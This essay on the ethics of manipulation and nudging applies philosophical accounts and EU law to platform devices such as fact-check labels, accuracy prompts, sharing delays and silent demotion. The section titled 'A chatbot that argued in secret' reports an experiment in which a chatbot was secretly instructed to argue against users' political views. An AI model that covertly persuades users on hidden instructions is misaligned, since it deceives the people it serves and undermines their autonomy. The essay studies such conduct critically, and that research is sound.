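Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. But not all influence between these two is manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of dressing smartly for a job interview, which influences the interviewer without giving much of a reason, but which few people would call manipulative.

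Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who popularised the word "nudge" with the economist Richard Thaler, called an influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate (*Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, 2016). *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) changes the test to whether the influence respects that capacity, and treats lies and deception separately. For example, an official might warn people that ignoring some advice will triple their risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The warning is true but worded to frighten people. Sunstein counts this as mild manipulation, though perhaps justified if it saves lives. He accepts that the definition is a little too broad, because a condescending person also fails to respect someone's judgement without necessarily manipulating them.

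Robert Noggle, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, looks at how influence affects a person's state of mind. Ideally, a person's beliefs are true, their attention goes to what matters for the choice, and their emotions fit the situation. In 1996 Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone fall short of these ideals. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, for example, Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unjustified jealousy. This definition does not easily cover nagging and threats to sulk, which need not involve any false belief. Noggle's 2025 version therefore defines manipulation as influence that works by causing a mistake, which can include giving in to pressure against one's better judgement. Sunstein is wary of this definition because a manipulator can also prevent a mistake, for instance by getting someone not to smoke.

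*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it. Online services are well placed to manipulate people because they hold detailed records of what each user responds to and can change the page for each one.

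One objection in the encyclopedia is that guilt trips and peer pressure are manipulative even though the target can see exactly what is going on. Susser and colleagues reply that once people notice an influence, they can take it into account like any other. The researchers also suspect that an obvious guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one.

### Whether nudges go around reasoning

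Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made an influential case against nudges in 2010, which Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes at length. Hausman and Welch distinguish freedom, meaning which options a person has, from autonomy, meaning how far people control their own evaluations and deliberation. A nudge leaves the options unchanged, but if it pushes people towards one of them by means other than rational persuasion, their choice partly reflects the designer's tactics. They think this can be worse than open force. A driver who wears a seat belt to avoid a fine still chooses, though from a limited set of options, while someone who brushes their teeth because of an effective subliminal message has lost some control over how they choose.

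They do not condemn every nudge. Some influence is unavoidable, since a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level. They also accept cooling-off periods, which correct a weakness in people's decisions without favouring either option. But they distinguish calculated influence from accidental influence, even when both are equally strong, because calculated influence imposes somebody's will.

The encyclopedia illustrates the same point with an example. Jones is riding a train to a job interview, and it is so crowded that passengers cannot help bumping into each other. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. He cannot excuse this by saying that some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, a feed has to put its posts in some order, but this does not justify every order a platform might choose.

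In *Nudges in a post-truth world* (2017), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that nudges can work through reasoning. He considers corrections that come from a source the audience finds congenial. In one experiment, a rebuttal of a myth about President Obama's policies worked on conservatives when a conservative news channel and think tank supplied it, but not when liberal ones did. Levy calls choosing such a messenger a "nudge to reason" because it appeals to a part of reasoning, though a critic might say it exploits tribal loyalty. He argues that people cannot check most claims themselves, so they have to judge whether a source is competent and means them well. Someone who speaks against their own side's interest therefore gives listeners a good reason to believe them.

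Levy's later paper *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* extends the argument to well-designed nudges in general. Levy argues there that such nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms that exist to respond to reasons. Levy's 2017 article relied on experiments in which corrections backfired, and later studies have mostly failed to find that result. But in *Nudges to reason* (2017), a reply to the philosopher Geoff Keeling, Levy denies that the argument depends on the backfire effect. Levy also allows in the reply that nudges to reason may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways.

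Choosing a messenger is one of those uses if the designer misrepresents who is speaking. For example, a platform could put an AI tool's name on fact-checkers' verdicts because, as Horne found, people who distrust the news respond more strongly to warnings from AI. It would then be using people's sound habit of judging the source to mislead them. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, raises a related worry that a designer can rely on people guiding themselves towards the designer's own ends, even if they reason well.

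### Four devices, four tests

A delay makes the user wait a few seconds before a share goes through. Silent demotion means the platform ranks a post lower without telling anyone, so fewer people see it. The table applies the definitions above to these two devices and to two that earlier experiments tested.

| Device | Sunstein | Noggle | Susser and colleagues | Hausman and Welch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
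| Explicit "false" label | Not manipulative | Not manipulative if the labeller believes it | Not manipulative | Acceptable, because it gives a reason |
| Accuracy prompt | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Its purpose may be hidden, but it corrects a weakness | Acceptable |
| Delay before sharing | Not manipulative if users know what it is | Depends on why people give up | Not manipulative if users know what it is | Acceptable if it covers every post |
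| Silent demotion | Manipulative | Depends on the impression it leaves | Plausibly manipulative | Objectionable |

An honest label is not manipulation under any of the four accounts. It is in plain view and gives readers relevant information, much like nutrition labels, which Susser and colleagues cite as a nudge that is not manipulative. Readers can also disagree with the label, and those who distrust fact-checkers often do.

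It is harder to judge whether the choice of which posts to label is manipulative. According to the encyclopedia, even accurate information might manipulate through what it leaves out. If a platform labelled only one party's false posts, every label could be true, but readers would still get a false idea of who spreads falsehoods. The implied truth effect, in which labels make unlabelled posts seem truer, is a milder case. Nobody intends this effect, so it is not manipulation in Noggle's sense. The philosopher Michael Klenk, however, defines manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons. By that standard, a platform that knew about the effect and did nothing to correct it could be accused of manipulation.

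Theories of manipulation also differ on honest mistakes. If a fact-checker sincerely labels a true post "false", readers acquire a false belief that nobody meant to give them. Noggle's 1996 definition does not count this as manipulation. Other definitions depend on whether the belief or reason is actually faulty, whatever the influencer thinks of it, so they come closer to counting the mistaken label as manipulation.

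An accuracy prompt seems the most respectful device because it asks a question and leaves the answer to the user. It directs attention to accuracy, which nearly always matters when people share news. Sunstein also accepts prompts that cite other people's opinions, as long as they report those opinions truthfully, because what others think can be part of a person's own deliberation.

But researchers have often hidden what the prompt was for. Participants in the 2020 COVID-19 experiment saw the question but weren't told its purpose, and some philosophers think a concealed purpose is what makes an influence manipulative. Susser and colleagues consider whether a nudge is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or tries to correct one. The disguised prompt is hidden but tries to correct a weakness, so the first criterion suggests it is manipulative and the second suggests it is not.

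A delay on every post resembles the cooling-off periods that Hausman and Welch accept. Delaying only the posts the platform dislikes favours one option, and Sunstein calls deliberate obstacles of this sort "sludge". Concealing the delay would also matter, because a user who saw a loading symbol that suggested a slow connection couldn't know that the wait was intentional.

On Noggle's 2025 account, whether a delay before sharing is manipulative depends on why people end up not sharing. Some will use the time to think and decide that the post is dubious. Others will still want to share it but lose patience, which looks more like a mistake caused by pressure. Data on shares can help distinguish the two, because reconsidering should reduce shares of false posts more than shares of true ones, whereas impatience should reduce both about equally.

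The accounts differ most over silent demotion. Sunstein defends default settings provided that the designer hides nothing, suppresses nothing and lets people opt out easily. Silent demotion fails all three conditions. For Susser and colleagues, the nearest comparison is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. They find this plausibly manipulative because it works outside people's awareness and relies on a bias, but say it may still be justified.

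Demotion is arguably not manipulation. A reader who never sees a false post has not formed a false belief about it, so demotion hardly counts as manipulation on Noggle's account. The philosopher Claudia Mills also reserves the word "manipulation" for some of the ways of interfering with how a person thinks, which excludes changes to the person's situation, such as demotion. Demotion can still create false impressions. Readers may think that hardly anyone holds an opinion when the platform has been hiding the posts that express it, and the author of a demoted post may conclude that nobody was interested.

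Platforms can also keep a nudge secret after any good reason for secrecy has passed. Most of Facebook's emergency feed changes in 2020 are still undisclosed, for example, so the people affected cannot judge whether they would have accepted them. But De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that people can resist a nudge even if it isn't transparent. For instance, a user who switches to a newest-first feed may avoid the effects of demotion without ever having heard of it.

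### Whether nudges work when announced

Experiments on other kinds of decision suggest that a platform can tell users about a nudge and still have it work. In 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating which treatments they would want if they became too ill to say. The form had a default answer. The researchers told participants about the default either before they chose or afterwards, with a chance to change their answers. The default still influenced their choices.

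Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) ran a laboratory experiment in which people could give money towards cutting carbon emissions. A default amount raised contributions. Telling participants that the default might influence them, telling them its purpose, or doing both did not significantly change the default's effect. *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings* (2021) cites three studies to support the view that explained nudges work as well as unexplained ones.

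Most of this evidence concerns defaults, which work partly because accepting them takes no effort, and announcing a default does not make it any easier to change. Disclosure might have a different effect on a prompt that works by surprise. The experiments on accuracy prompts offer some indirect evidence, and they give no sign that prompts need disguise. In the pooled surveys, prompts with the disguised question about one headline worked no better than those without it, many of which openly appealed to the value of accuracy. The adverts on Facebook and Twitter also openly urged users to think about accuracy.

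Telling people where a message comes from may not make it less persuasive either. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which researchers showed more than 1,500 Americans messages about public policy, labelled as the work of an AI or a human expert. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points, and the labels made no difference, even though most participants believed the labels.

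Disclosing a nudge answers only part of Hausman and Welch's objection. The 2021 study of nudges and autonomy points out that a nudge may still work through something people would not consider a good reason, such as which option is nearest. A person can know this and be influenced anyway. Disclosure lets people object to a nudge, but does not by itself make the nudge work by giving them reasons.

### A chatbot that argued in secret

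People who fear hidden influence assume that concealment makes it more powerful. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a case where this might be true. They built a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT and paid American voters to use it. After giving people four weeks to get used to the chatbot, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

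One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, and everyone else chatted about an unrelated topic.

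The researchers then treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote on a ballot proposal. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a three-question scale, which can detect smaller changes, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

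The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added two features partway through to encourage talk about economics. Even among people whom the covert arguments reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A typical covert conversation had 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in a typical open one.

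Because the amount of argument differed so much, the experiment does not show that openness makes persuasion stronger. An earlier test on the same platform suggests that similar instructions can work when the subject comes up. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present social media favourably to some and to give others a balanced view. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and by 0.101 three weeks later.

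Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely than the comparison group to say that it was trying to persuade them and seemed biased (by 0.13 and 0.12 standard deviations), and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. After the open conversation, people rated the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them, and it persuaded them even though they recognized the attempt. Defining manipulation as hidden influence may therefore identify the most disrespectful kind of influence, but it does not identify the most powerful.

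The researchers tested one little-discussed policy, and participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. A company could also train a model to persuade, which may work better than instructing it to. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could detect covert persuasion because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Silent demotion is harder to detect this way because users have no record of the posts the platform did not show them.

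### Consent and the emotion experiment

In 2012, Facebook's data scientists altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to find out whether emotions spread through a social network. Users who saw fewer posts with positive words then used fewer positive words themselves, and those who saw fewer posts with negative words used fewer negative ones. Sunstein writes that the result caused alarm because it showed that a platform could manipulate its users' feelings.

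When the researchers hid positive posts, users wrote only about one fewer positive word in every thousand. Most of the anger after publication in 2014 was about consent. The researchers argued that users had agreed to the research by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened an account. The journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, later published a statement of concern that the study may not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and of letting people opt out.

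Accepting a long policy is weak consent, because people can accept it without knowing what they are agreeing to. Someone who agrees that a company may use their data to improve its service has not obviously agreed to let it try to make them sadder. By the accounts above, the experiment was also a clear case of hidden influence. Users had no way to know that anyone had altered their feeds, and the change did not help them decide anything.

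Facebook's trial of accuracy prompts did not recruit volunteers either. But users could see the prompts and ignore them, and the prompts concerned a choice they were already making. In the 2020 election experiments, researchers changed feeds in ways users could not see, but asked for their consent first. Asking for consent does not spoil such an experiment, because researchers can explain that feeds may change without saying which participants will see a change. However, volunteers may differ from other users.

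If only experiments require consent, Facebook could have hidden positive posts from every user, with no comparison group and no publication, and no journal would have objected. Users would have had less protection, and nobody would have learned how the change affected them. If consent matters, it matters for the ordinary feed too. A platform could ask for it through a setting that explains what it demotes and lets users turn the demotion off.

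### Steering people towards the truth

Some people would say that consent is unnecessary when the aim is to help people believe what is true. The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the term "epistemic paternalism" for this in 1991. His main example was the courtroom, where judges withhold some evidence, such as a defendant's past crimes, because jurors might give it too much weight. Jurors have no say in this, but Goldman argued that it can be justified if it leads to more accurate verdicts.

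Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij developed a fuller defence in the 2013 book *Epistemic Paternalism*. A practice is paternalistic in this sense if it interferes with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, to improve what they believe or know. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that people overestimate their own judgement, so those who most need help will often decline it. The interference is justified only if it fits with other moral considerations and the evidence makes it very likely that everyone affected will be better informed, or at least no worse informed.

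General warnings about fake news fail the second condition because they lower belief in true stories as well as false ones. Labels on particular posts do better, but a label wrongly placed on a true post leaves its readers worse informed. An average improvement is therefore not enough, and the platform would need a quick way to correct its mistakes. Hiding unreliable sources may also fail the condition, since Meta's 2020 experiment found no measurable improvement in what people believed. Removing false posts may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as protecting people whom the sharers would harm, but those reasons are not paternalistic towards the reader.

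Labels hardly interfere with inquiry, since they add information without removing any. Epistemic paternalism therefore describes silent demotion much better than it describes labelling. Accuracy prompts lie between the two. They interrupt users without asking, but users still judge each post for themselves when deciding what to share.

All of this assumes that someone knows what is true. Judges apply published rules, and a higher court can overrule them. A platform's fact-checkers also publish their reasons, but the company decides what happens to the posts they rate. *Be Happy*, a review of the ethics of behavioural policy, describes a concern that widespread nudging would shift decisions from citizens to technocrats and give people fewer occasions to reason together. One response is to require agreement across viewpoints before a note appears, though this leaves many false political posts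 uncorrected. Accuracy prompts avoid the problem because nobody has to rule on any post, but they do nothing about a falsehood that most people believe.

### Teaching people to judge for themselves

Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff (2017) propose "boosts" as an alternative to nudges. A boost improves a skill, such as judging a risk or checking a website, and leaves people to use it for their own purposes. A boost needs the learner's cooperation, so nobody can give one in secret. Its effect should also outlast the lesson, whereas a nudge typically stops working when the designer removes it.

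Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, accepts nudging as a technique but rejects its usual justification, that people are irrational. He argues that this justification blames individual minds for social problems, draws attention away from the institutions that exploit people, and wrongly suggests that education is hopeless. In his own research, he teaches people to work with absolute risks, which would protect them from being misled by an official who says only that a risk has tripled.

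Boosts respect people's judgement more clearly than any other method discussed here, but the evidence that they work on social media is modest. In the 16-country experiment, tips for spotting false news improved people's sharing decisions less than an accuracy prompt did, and a video on recognising manipulation had no detectable effect on the links that Twitter users posted. Tips may still suit people who lack the skill to spot false news as well as a reminder to think about accuracy, as some participants in Kenya and Nigeria seemed to.

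Time also limits what boosts can do. A Facebook user saw 250 posts a day in 2020, and spending a minute checking each would take more than four hours. Even a skilled reader has to take most posts on trust, so others still need to check posts too. Boosts also depend on motivation. People who sign up for a lesson probably care about accuracy already, a problem Ahlstrom-Vij raises about any voluntary help.

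### What European law forbids

Article 25 of the European Union's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban does not apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. Under the article, the European Commission may issue guidance on particular practices, such as making some choices more prominent than others, repeatedly asking for a choice the user has already made, and making it harder to leave a service than to join it.

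The law does not define manipulation, so courts could end up choosing between accounts like those above. The preamble says a practice can break the rule either intentionally or through its effect. This is broader than the definitions from Noggle (1996) and from Susser and colleagues, which both require intent.

An accurate "false" label is unlikely to break this rule, since it helps people make an informed decision. Article 35 of the Act also lists giving users more information through the interface as one way the largest platforms can reduce risks to society. Misleading labels are more likely to break the rule. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly over its blue tick. The tick had once meant that Twitter had verified the account holder's identity, but X sold it to subscribers without meaningful checks. The Commission held that this design deceived users about whether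 accounts were authentic. By the same reasoning, a platform could break the rule by marking posts as "fact-checked" when nobody had checked them.

It is less clear whether delays and prompts count as manipulation. A screen that asks "Are you sure?" every time someone shares a post resembles the example of repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made. A platform could reply that each post is a new choice, and that a moment's thought makes the decision more informed. This defence would be stronger if the screen gave a reason and users could dismiss it with one tap.

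Silent demotion fits Article 25 awkwardly because it changes what the interface contains more than how it presents a choice. Two other articles deal with it more directly. Article 17 generally requires a platform that demotes a post for being illegal or against its terms to tell the author and give reasons, and Article 27 requires platforms to publish the main criteria by which they rank content. But the notice does not go to the people who would have seen the post, so readers in Europe can learn how the ranking works in general without learning which posts it has demoted.
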